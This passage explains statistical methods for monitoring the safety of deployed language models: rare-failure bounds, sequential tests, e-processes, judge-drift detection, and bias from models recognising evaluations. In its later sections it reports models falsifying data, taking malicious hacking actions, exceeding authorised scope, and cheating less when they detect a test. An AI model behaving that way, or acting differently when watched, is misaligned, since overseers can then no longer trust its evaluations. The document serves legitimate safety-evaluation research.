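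Changes also don't arrive at a constant rate. Many follow an update, and the best time to test for those is right after it. For the rest, the textbook chapter gives a rule, attributed to Keller, that the number of checks per week should be proportional to the square root of the current risk. If hidden changes are four times as likely in the month after a release, the evaluator should test twice as often during that month. Equipment that wears out needs more frequent checks as it ages. In one of Kaio and Osaki's examples, the best schedule has the first check after 123 hours and the second 77 hours later, with the gaps shrinking slightly each time after that. Three simpler approximations had costs within half a percent of this schedule's, so Kaio and Osaki recommend whichever is easiest to use.

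### Failures too rare to appear in a test

All these calculations assume that the test produces some failures to count. For the most serious behaviour there may be none. If a failure has probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n independent trials without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. For 400 clean responses the bound is 0.75%. (The Wilson interval mentioned earlier gives a slightly higher limit, since it leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end.)

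Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, but warns that seeing no cases of a side effect does not show that a drug never causes it. The review advises readers to ask how carefully the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make a side effect that nobody has observed look more common than it is. The bound shows how high a rate the trial could have missed, and is a poor estimate of the rate itself. Greater confidence requires a larger numerator, about 4.6 for a 99% bound. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that lets researchers choose the confidence level.

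A chatbot that answers a million requests a day and fails on one in 10,000 fails 100 times a day. Showing that the rate is lower than this would take 30,000 responses without a failure. The 52-run budget yields 20,800 responses in a year, which can be pooled only if the system stayed the same throughout. They also all come from the same 400 prompts, so they don't test any dangerous request missing from that set.

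Detecting a change in such a rate is even harder. To have an 80% chance of noticing that it has doubled from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 235,000 responses in each round, or nearly 600 runs of the 400-prompt test. Live traffic would provide that many in six hours. But somebody would have to check the flagged answers, because if the judge wrongly flags even one safe answer in 1,000, false reports will outnumber real failures ten to one.

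In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to learn more from a test that produces no harmful responses. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour, rather than recording only whether each response was harmful. A query that the model refuses every time in a small test may still produce the harmful behaviour once in 100,000 attempts. Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they tried to predict how high those probabilities would go.

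Their method fits a line to the ten riskiest queries in the test, relating the rarity of a query to a transformed version of its elicitation probability, −log(−log p). Under this fit, each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks towards zero by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest query in 10,000 will elicit the behaviour about 0.2% of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

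They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For the probability of one particular harmful answer, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ten, was wrong by a factor of about 250. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts came within a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. Their method produced these 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

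In a more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one query would succeed in more than half its attempts. They also varied the system prompt and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 when no system prompt in the small test had made the bad choice the more likely one. They caution that answers to such questions may not match what a model does in open-ended use.

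A forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten or more is not enough to certify a system as safe, but it is more informative than a clean score. A model can get a clean score whether its worst query succeeds once in a thousand attempts or once in a million. The forecast's main weakness is that it assumes users will send the same kinds of query as the test. Attackers change their approach when one fails, and the researchers did not test for this. They also never forecast for more than about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, whereas a large company would have to forecast for billions of queries from a set of 1,000.

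The researchers suggest using the same measurements for monitoring. If the highest elicitation probability in a fixed set rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 between two rounds, the developer gets a warning before any harmful response appears. Estimating such small probabilities by repeated sampling takes a very large number of samples, but reading the model's own token probabilities takes one pass per query. Developers can do this for their own models, but outside evaluators often can't, because most of the endpoints that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues could reach did not return those probabilities.

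## Checking repeatedly without accumulating false alarms

Testing more often gives an evaluator more chances to mistake noise for a change. As calculated earlier, independent weekly rounds at the 5% significance level have a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year, with between two and three expected on average. With monthly rounds, the chance is still 46%.

Some evaluators would instead add each week's responses to the earlier ones and test the growing total. False alarms then build up more slowly, because each test shares most of its data with the previous one. *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) gives the chance of at least one false alarm when testing at the 5% level as 14% after five equally spaced tests, 19% after ten and 32% after fifty. The chance keeps rising towards 100%, so anyone who keeps adding data and testing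 for long enough will find a "significant" change in a model that has not changed.

Warnings against using interim results to decide when to stop collecting data date back to the 1940s, when a statistician noticed the practice in research on extrasensory perception (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022, *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*). The warnings had little effect. In an anonymous survey the paper cites, 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. An evaluator who watches a running score on a dashboard can easily do the same.

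### A stricter level for each look

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the rounds. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year at or below 5%, even if the rounds are not independent. The table shows how this division affects the minimum detectable change when the evaluator spreads 52 runs of the 400 prompts over a year and compares each round with the one before.

| Schedule | Level per round | Minimum detectable change at 5% per round | At the stricter level |
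|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 1.25% | 0.87 points | 1.0 points |
| Monthly | 0.42% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Weekly | 0.10% | 3.1 | 4.6 |

When the looks share data, dividing the significance level by the number of looks is stricter than necessary. Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* how McPherson gave doctors the correct levels in a two-page note. For ten looks at accumulating data, the level is 1.07% per look, about twice what division allows.

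Statisticians later designed sets of limits, called group-sequential boundaries, for a planned number of looks. Pocock's version applies the same limit each time. With five looks, that limit is 2.41 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. O'Brien and Fleming's version starts at 4.56 and falls to 2.04 at the fifth look. Only a very large early difference can stop the test, but a test that runs to the end loses almost no sensitivity. Lan and DeMets made the timing of looks flexible by fixing in advance how much of the 5% false-alarm rate to use as the data come in. *Interim Analysis*, a paper on their method, shows how to compute such limits. For each look, the statistician calculates the chance of crossing the limit for the first time if there is no real difference, and adjusts the limits until these chances add up to 5%.

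These boundaries suit a single round with a known maximum size, such as a comparison of two model versions that may use up to ten runs each. Checks on a deployed chatbot have no planned end, so there is no fixed number of checks over which to spread the 5% false-alarm rate.

### Wald's test of two rates

In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which has no fixed sample size. It compares two exact hypotheses after every observation and stops once the evidence favours one of them strongly enough. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot's rate of unsafe responses is still 5% or has risen to 10%. The evidence ratio is the probability of the results so far at a rate of 10%, divided by their probability at 5%. It starts at 1. An unsafe response is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it doubles the ratio. A safe response multiplies the ratio by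 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947.

The evaluator chooses α, the acceptable chance of a false alarm, and β, the acceptable chance of missing the rise. Wald's rule is to raise the alarm when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, and to conclude that the rate is still 5% when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α). With α = 5% and β = 20%, the two limits are 16 and 0.21. Each failure doubles the ratio, so four straight failures raise the alarm (2⁴ = 16), while 29 straight passes end the test without an alarm.

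Most tests last longer than that because passes cancel out much of the effect of failures. The average is roughly 80 responses if the true rate is 5% and roughly 92 if it is 10%, while a conventional test with the same error rates needs about 150. The test saves fewer responses when the true rate is between the two. At 7.2%, passes and failures balance, so the average rises to around 115, and a few tests run much longer.

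The prompts also have to be run in random order. In the earlier example of 400 prompts, 40 prompts fail half the time and the rest never do. If those 40 came first, five failures in the first ten responses would raise the ratio to 24. The test would signal an alarm even though the violation rate was still 5%.

### A running product for any number of looks

Wald's test ends in a verdict for one hypothesis or the other, and the evaluator has to fix the stopping rule beforehand. Ramdas and colleagues describe a family of tests without these restrictions. In the chatbot example, the evaluator drops the lower limit and keeps updating the ratio for as long as it is useful. The ratio is then an e-process, a running measure of the evidence against a hypothesis, here that the violation rate is 5%.

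They explain the idea as a betting game. A gambler starts with $1 and stakes her money on each response in turn. A failure doubles what she has, and a pass costs her 5.3% of it. If the violation rate really is 5%, the game is fair, because on average each bet multiplies her money by

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1

She could still get rich by luck. In 1939 Jean Ville proved a limit on how often this happens: in a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in twenty. In symbols, if Eₜ is the product after t responses,

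P(Eₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

To limit the chance of a false alarm to 5%, the evaluator raises the alarm when the product reaches 20. Ville's inequality guarantees this limit across all checks combined, so the evaluator can check the product after each response, stop early or continue past the planned end. This makes the e-process an anytime-valid test.

If the true rate is 10%, the game favours the gambler, and the logarithm of her money grows by an average of 0.1 × ln 2 + 0.9 × ln 0.947, or about 0.0207, per response. Reaching $20 requires growth of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes roughly 145 responses. The real average is slightly higher because her money usually overshoots $20.

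A bet on the wrong rate can miss a real rise. If the violation rate rises only to 6%, a gambler who bets on 10% still tends to lose money and will usually never reach $20. She can protect herself by dividing the dollar equally among bets on 6%, 10% and 20%, which is allowed because an average of e-processes is itself an e-process. If the true rate is 10%, splitting the dollar adds at most about 53 responses to the number she needs. Small rises are slow to detect however she bets. Even if she correctly put the whole dollar on 6%, she would need about 3,000 responses.

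The same method gives a running estimate of the violation rate. The evaluator keeps one e-process for every possible rate and discards a rate when its e-process reaches 20. The remaining rates form a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval has this guarantee only for one sample size chosen in advance. The stronger guarantee requires wider intervals. One common construction for averages gives intervals at least 1.5 times as wide as ordinary ones, so it needs more than twice as much data for the same precision.

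### How much sensitivity the freedom costs

At a true rate of 10%, the e-process raises the alarm by the 150th response in a little over 60% of cases, compared with about 80% for a conventional test planned for 150 responses. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a larger gap from simulated school studies. With 200 pupils per group, an e-process had found the effect in 21% of studies, while a conventional test planned for that size would find it in 52%. However, when there was no effect, repeated checking with an ordinary test had produced false positives in 19.5% of studies by 100 pupils per group, compared with about 2% for the e-processes.

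Group-sequential boundaries detect real effects more often than e-processes when the looks at the data are planned. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a drug trial with 20 equally spaced looks and a target of 2.5% false positives. Ordinary methods without a correction gave 13% to 15%. Among the valid methods, a group-sequential boundary found a real effect 86.1% of the time and an e-process 72.3%. The e-process did better when the analyst monitored the data continuously, which favours using boundaries for a planned round of evaluations and e-processes for a live feed.

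Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, argue that the large loss of sensitivity is avoidable. In their example, a conventional test detected an effect 90% of the time and an e-process only 44%. They say existing anytime-valid methods often need nearly twice the sample to match a conventional test. Their alternative starts from an ordinary test with a planned final size. At each look, the analyst calculates the probability that this test would reject at the end if the remaining data were generated with no effect, and stops if that probability is high enough. The method detected the effect 91% of the time and needed at most 2% more data. Because it requires a planned end, it doesn't solve the problem of monitoring a system indefinitely.

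Comparing tests at one sample size also leaves out an advantage of sequential tests, which can stop early when the effect is large. A conventional test has to be large enough to detect the smallest effect that matters, even if the real effect turns out to be much bigger. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) gives an example in which a conventional test needs 2,676 observations for 95% power. A sequential test checked only at that point has 73% power. But when it was used as intended, with a check after every observation and no fixed end, it took fewer than 2,676 observations on average.

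A conventional test is therefore the better choice just after a known update, because the evaluator knows when to test and can plan how many responses to collect. The evaluator can't time a test this way if the change could come in any week.

### Why the evidence has to restart

An e-process takes longer to detect a change if it has already run for months on a system that was behaving acceptably. While the violation rate stays at 5%, the logarithm of the gambler's money falls by about 0.017 per response, so after ten weekly runs of 400 prompts she has almost nothing left. If the rate then rises to 10%, she needs about 3,400 responses to win back her losses and reach $20. She would have needed 145 if she had just started.

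The CUSUM chart introduced earlier avoids this by restoring her to $1 whenever she falls below it. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write the rule as

Mₜ = Lₜ × max(Mₜ₋₁, 1)

where Lₜ is the factor for the latest response, here 2 or 0.947. Taking logarithms turns this into the running total described earlier, with a failure adding 0.69 and a pass subtracting 0.054. When the rates before and after the change are both known, no other method with the same frequency of false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay.

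The top-ups are free money, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. Shin and colleagues replace it with a similar argument for what they call e-detectors. In one version, the gambler receives a new dollar before every response and stakes everything she has:

Mₜ = Lₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + 1)

As long as nothing has changed, the game is fair, so after t responses she holds t dollars on average. If the evaluator raises the alarm when she holds A dollars, the first false alarm comes after at least A responses on average. Statisticians call the average wait for a false alarm the average run length.

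Suppose the chatbot gets 400 test prompts a week and the evaluator will accept one false alarm every five years. Then A is 5 × 52 × 400, or 104,000. If the rate rises to 10%, the alarm takes roughly ln(104,000)/0.0207, or 560 responses, to go off. That is about ten days of testing.

Shin and colleagues test the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's points margin in each game. They look for a change from an average margin of −1 or worse to one above +1, and assume only that no team wins by more than 80 points. They set the detector to run for at least 1,000 games on average before a false alarm, and it signals an improvement during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned. An evaluator could monitor a safety score the same way, since a violation rate also has fixed upper and lower limits.

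### Two promises about false alarms

Even if false alarms average one every five years, the first may come much sooner. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) shows that the chance of a false alarm within the first m responses is at most m/A, which in the example is 20% for the first year. If false alarms arrive at random at the permitted rate, the chance of at least one in five years is 63%.

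The stricter promise is a 95% chance of never having a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. The gambler must then fund every restart out of her original dollar, so she divides it among all possible starting times, which leaves very little for bets that start late. With the shares that Saha and Ramdas suggest, detecting a rise to 10% takes about 880 responses if the rise happens after one year and about 970 if it happens after five, compared with 560 under the weaker promise. Shin and colleagues also describe the detection delay under the stricter promise as typically growing with the logarithm of the time before the change.

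For routine monitoring, where staff can investigate a false alarm and restart the chart, the weaker guarantee is usually enough. The stricter one makes more sense if an alarm would automatically withdraw a product. The evaluator should state which guarantee applies, because "a 5% false-alarm rate" could mean 5% per check, 5% over the system's lifetime, or one false alarm every twenty checks.

### Ending a benchmark run early

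Researchers have begun to use sequential methods to shorten evaluations of language models. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock's boundaries to the stored results of 206 models that work with images and text. Estimating a model's score to within 2.5 points took 20% of the benchmark. Estimating it to within 2 points took about 30%, and to within 1.5 points about half.

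They also compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the method usually saved at least 60% of the work. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically ran through all the data without reaching a conclusion. The researchers could shorten some of these comparisons by declaring two models equivalent once the difference was clearly under 2 points. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make benchmarks more efficient, also warns that close models may need almost the full set. Safety tests are usually rerun to detect a small change, so the method will often save little work.

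Pilditch, of the UK AI Security Institute, reports even larger savings in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) with optstop, a program that keeps testing where a score is still uncertain and stops where it is precise enough. In nine trials of about 200 questions with ten repeats each, the program would have skipped 57% to 97% of the planned responses. Scores from the shortened tests differed from the full ones by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 at most.

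These savings would be smaller for many safety tests. Ten repeats leave plenty to cut, and Pilditch expects smaller savings from designs with fewer repeats. The target was an interval 5 points wide, which is too wide to distinguish a violation rate of 5% from one of 7%. None of the nine trials measured safety. If a score is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before deciding whether to stop, to avoid missing rare events. The lowest score in the nine trials was about 5%, so the trials did not test this safeguard, though Pilditch tested it separately.

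The program's intervals are also Bayesian, meaning they combine the data with prior assumptions, and they lack the guarantee of a confidence sequence. In one of Pilditch's simulations, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Hsu and Shekhar's confidence sequences for benchmark scores are a better choice for a guarantee that holds even if testing stops early. They remain valid even if older models' results predict the new model's answers poorly.

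### Watching deployed models and agents

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), by Podkopaev and Ramdas, argues that a good monitor should ignore harmless changes in the incoming data. For example, a chatbot's users might start asking about a new film without making unsafe answers more common. The paper's monitor uses confidence sequences to track the model's error rate, or another measure of risk, and warns only if the risk has risen significantly. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) extends the approach to changes that begin at an unknown time, and finds that more harmful changes take less time to detect.

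*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) controls false alarms while tracking the average risk since monitoring began. Like an e-process that never restarts, this average is slow to reflect a recent change. If a system has given 4,000 responses at a violation rate of 5% and the rate then doubles, the average takes another 1,000 responses to reach 6%.

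Other researchers monitor a single output or task instead of the whole system. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm as soon as a safety signal falls below a set threshold while the model is still producing its output. The operator can then halt the response, call on a stronger checker or ask a person to review it. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies sequential testing to AI agents. After each step, a second model scores the agent's work so far, and the test uses these scores to estimate whether the task will fail.

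The 1/α limit assumes an exact evidence ratio, but Sadhuka and colleagues had to estimate theirs from past tasks. In their experiments, a refined version of the limit produced too many false alarms on two of three datasets. Only one of those two has published figures, which show a false alarm rate of 41% when 40% was allowed. Using the second model's raw scores gave 60%. The researchers then tried setting the limit from the highest ratios that past successful tasks had reached. This reduced false alarms to 31% and still caught 78% of failing tasks. A few hundred past tasks were enough to set the limit this way.

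### When the assumptions fail

An e-process allows responses to depend on each other, but as long as nothing has changed, the chance that the next response is a failure must never exceed 5%, whatever came before. Live traffic can easily break this rule. Someone who finds a working jailbreak may send it five times in a row. Five straight failures raise the product from 1 to 32, enough for an alarm, even if the average violation rate is still 5%. Taking only one response from each user would prevent this particular false alarm. The group-sequential test that Arviv and colleagues use has a similar problem because it assumes independent observations.

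Ordinary cycles in traffic can also cause false alarms. Suppose the violation rate is normally 4% by day and 7% at night, when more people try to provoke the chatbot. A monitor with a baseline of 5% will accumulate false evidence of an increase every night. The evaluator could raise the baseline to 7%, but detecting a rise to a constant 10% would then take about 490 responses instead of 145. A fixed set of test prompts avoids this problem.

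The baseline is only an estimate. Suppose a single run in March gave a violation rate of 5%, but the true rate was 6%. The gambler's bets are then slightly in her favour even though nothing has changed, and her chance of ever reaching $20 can be as high as 21%. If the true rate was above 7.2%, she is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

A cautious evaluator can use the top of the March confidence interval as the baseline. Extra runs in March lower this baseline, which makes every later alarm faster. With one run of the same 400 prompts, the baseline is about 6.5%, and detecting a rise to 10% takes about 340 responses. With ten runs, it falls to 5.5%, and detecting the same rise takes about 190.

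Saha and Ramdas's detector doesn't need a separate baseline. It checks every constant rate the system might have had and raises the alarm only when none of them fits the data. It does need a long enough record from before the change, because if the violation rate doubles on the first day of monitoring, no analysis of that record alone can distinguish the system from one that always had the higher rate.

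## Telling a change in the model from a change in the test

A valid alarm shows that the scores have changed, but the cause may be the test. The company that supplies the judge may have updated it. The evaluator may have revised the prompts, or found better ways to elicit what the model can do. The model may have learned the prompts in training, or become better at recognising a test. Any of these can change a score without changing how the system treats its users.

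Suppose a judge marks 20 of 400 responses as unsafe, and after an update it also marks eight borderline ones, raising the violation rate from 5% to 7%. Repeating the evaluation will confirm the rise but won't show whether the model or the judge caused it. A developer who blames the model may withdraw a harmless update, while one who habitually blames the judge may leave a real fault unfixed.

### Checking the judge against fixed answers

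Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested a monitor designed to tell a change in the model from a change in the test. In the common arrangement it builds on, a cheap judge scores every response and a stronger, more expensive judge scores a sample. An e-process, the running measure of evidence described earlier, tracks the evidence that quality has fallen. But the strong judge may also have changed, so Li adds anchors, which are stored responses that people have already scored. At regular intervals the current strong judge scores an anchor, and a second e-process tracks the gap between its score and the human one. Changes to the product cannot affect this gap, because the anchors and their human scores stay fixed.

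Let g be the gap on the latest anchor, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and q the average gap when monitoring began. Each anchor multiplies the evidence that the judge has become stricter by

1 + λ(q − g)

where λ is the size of the bet, set from earlier anchors. As long as the judge stays the same, g equals q on average and the bet is fair. A mirror-image process looks for a more lenient judge. With five scoring criteria and two directions there are ten such processes, and each must reach 100 to raise an alarm, which keeps the overall chance of a false one at or below 10%.

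A stricter judge also lowers the scores of new responses, so the main alarm may go off before the anchor alarm. The monitor therefore waits for some further items, the guard window, before attributing the drop to the product. It returns "system" if the main alarm has gone off and the anchor alarm has not gone off by the end of the window. It returns "judge" if the anchor alarm goes off before the main alarm, without it, or within the window after it, and "none" if neither goes off. When both the product and the judge have changed, the intended verdict is "judge", because the main alarm is then based on unreliable scores. That verdict does not rule out a real decline in the product, so staff have to look for one after checking the new judge.

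Li used two public datasets with human scores. HelpSteer2 contains assistants' answers, rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and TL;DR contains summaries. For each condition, Li simulated 60 streams of 1,200 items, with the change at item 300. In the main set-up, the strong judge scored 30% of the items and, after every fifth item, one of 200 anchors.

One of the changes was a real switch of judge version, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The new judge gave slightly higher scores on most criteria, by at most 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. The monitor returned "judge" in all 60 HelpSteer2 streams and in 50 of the 60 TL;DR streams, typically 500 to 550 items after the change. It never returned "system", partly because, as Li points out, the main alarm responds only to falling scores, and a judge that gives higher scores won't trigger it.

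A stricter judge is the harder case. Li created one by instructing the original model to choose the lower score when undecided, and another by lowering its scores by 0.25. The table shows how many of 60 streams wrongly received the verdict "system" when only the judge had changed.

| Change in the judge | Anchors | Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | 200, one every 5 items | 50 items | 10 | 3 |
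| Stricter instructions | 200, one every 5 items | 300 items | 3 | 0 |
| Artificial reduction | 200, one every 5 items | 50 items | 0 | 5 |
| Artificial reduction | 50, one every 20 items | 50 items | 48 | 58 |

With too few anchors, the method gave the wrong answer most of the time. The anchor alarm took more than 400 items to go off, compared with 120 to 140 in the main set-up, and the main alarm had usually gone off about 300 items earlier. A team that trusted the verdict would have rolled back a product that had not declined. A wider guard window reduces such mistakes but delays the verdict when the product really has declined.

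Li also tried simpler detectors on the same anchor scores. A rolling z-test, which repeats an ordinary significance test on recent data after every new score, gave false alarms on 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of unchanged TL;DR ones, compared with 3% for the e-processes. A carefully tuned detector related to the CUSUM chart gave few false alarms, but detected the real version change in only 8% of HelpSteer2 streams and 40% of TL;DR ones.

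The main set-up cost about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score every item. The sample accounted for 0.30, the anchors for 0.20 and the cheap judge for about 0.125. This set-up detected 41 of 60 real declines in the product on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. A version costing 0.21 on the same scale missed most of the declines on HelpSteer2.

These data measure the quality of responses rather than their safety, which affects the choice of anchors. Suppose the anchors are 200 random responses from a chatbot with a violation rate of 5%, and ten of them are unsafe. If an updated judge misses a fifth of violations, the measured rate falls to 4%, but only two anchor labels change. If 100 of the anchors were unsafe, twenty labels would change. Safety evaluators should therefore fill the anchor set with unsafe and borderline responses. They should also cover every topic that matters,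 because Li's pooled anchors are weak at detecting a judge that has changed on only one topic.

### Simpler controls between rounds

An evaluator who tests in rounds can keep an old model and rerun it beside the new one. Suppose the old model scored 5% in March and the new one scores 8% in June. If the old model scores 7% when rerun with June's prompts, judge and elicitation, the change in the test accounts for two of the three points and the change in the model for one. With single runs and noise like that in the earlier example, each of these differences has a standard deviation of at least 1.1 points, so the evaluator needs several repeats to trust these estimates.

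OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) follows this approach in part. It gives current scores for earlier models alongside Astra's and warns that scores in older cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and datasets have changed. But the earlier models' scores come from their latest versions, which may differ from the ones OpenAI launched. A reference model works as a control only if it doesn't change. Outside evaluators can't ensure this through an API, so they are better off with a public-weight model run on their own machines.

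Old models are also poor references when the test is built from prompts that made them fail. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) using attacker models instructed to break past GPT models, so it expected those models to do worse than Astra. Chance can make such a gap look larger. In the earlier example, the model failed each of 40 prompts about half the time. If the evaluator makes a new test from the 20 or so it failed in March, the old model's recorded failure rate on them is 100%, but an identical model would fail only about half of them in June. Rerunning the old model corrects this error, since it too would now fail about half, but not the bias from prompts aimed at weaknesses that only the old model had.

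If the prompts have to change, the evaluator can run the old and new versions of the test on the same model for at least one round. Even small revisions can change the results a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. An evaluator who made that edit between two rounds, without running both versions on the same model, could have reported a thirtyfold improvement in an unchanged model. When OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests in September, it published Astra's results on the new versions as well as the old ones.

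Re-marking stored transcripts isolates the effect of a new judge better than rerunning the evaluation, because the responses are identical and token sampling adds no noise. If the old judge found 20 violations in March's 400 responses and the new one finds 28 in the same set, the change of judge accounts for the rise from 5% to 7%. This works even if the provider has withdrawn both the old judge and the old model, as long as the March marks are on file. When Li had about 1,500 HelpSteer2 items marked again under the stricter instructions, the average helpfulness score fell by 0.15, and only 45% of the individual scores stayed the same. For an agent, the transcript has to include tool calls and their results, or the new judge will be marking less than the old one did.

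A model is less likely to have trained on prompts that evaluators keep private. If its scores improve on the public prompts but stay flat on comparable private ones, it has probably learned the public test. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's exposure to old software vulnerabilities might have affected its 100% score on ExploitBench, so it built a new version covering June to August 2026. In the jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. A private set becomes less reliable with use, because every run through an API sends the prompts to the company that trains the model. Evaluators can slow this by keeping part of the set unused until a result needs checking.

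These controls also depend on knowing which system ran. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares variants of the same underlying model with different safeguards. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Two refusal scores for "GPT-6.2 Astra" could therefore be at opposite ends of the scale even without any run-to-run variation.

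### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test, is harder to control for. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate u when it takes a situation to be real and at rate v when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the test's prompts, the expected score is

(1 − a)u + av

In real use the rate is u, provided the model doesn't mistake its users for testers. The score is therefore wrong by a(u − v). This error doesn't depend on the number of runs, so more repeats only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. If a rises from one model to the next, the score can improve while u stays the same.

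An experiment by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests how large the effect could be. peralice gave two Anthropic models a task that tempts them to cheat, then added a line to the prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if 34% and 7% were a model's true values of u and v, and its share of recognised tests rose from 30% to 60%, its score would fall from 26% to 18% with no improvement for users.

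Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran into the problem when it tested Astra for OpenAI. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. With 10,000 runs, the margin of error for Astra was below a tenth of a percentage point. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest setting. Given this and the three-day testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

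Some of the improvement from Sol to Astra might therefore be a false trend. OpenAI announced that, on a new test, the rate at which models exceeded their authorised scope on difficult or impossible tasks fell from 48% for Sol to 0% for Astra. In a test of this kind with a planted target, OpenAI found that models reasoned much more about grading and oversight than in its simulation of ordinary use. Astra mostly considered whether the task was deliberately impossible. But Sol also reasoned about how the trap was built, so suspicion alone does not seem to explain the difference.

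The trend continued in November with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the card reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and similar results on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores as a sign of losing ground. The formula supports this reading if models behave better when they recognise a test, because an equal score with a higher a then implies a higher u. The formula does not support it if awareness has little effect on what the new model does.

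Developers have published less about how evaluation awareness influences behaviour than about awareness itself. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states, which linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became safer or more harmful, or by how much.

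Other evidence suggests that the effect may be small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on their behaviour. OpenAI's simulation of ordinary use also suggests a small effect. The company took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and had both models produce the final step. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. Even if the models had hidden all their misbehaviour in those cases, scaling up from the rest would give about 38 flags for Astra and 75 for Sol, so the improvement would remain. This correction misses any awareness that a model does not put into words.

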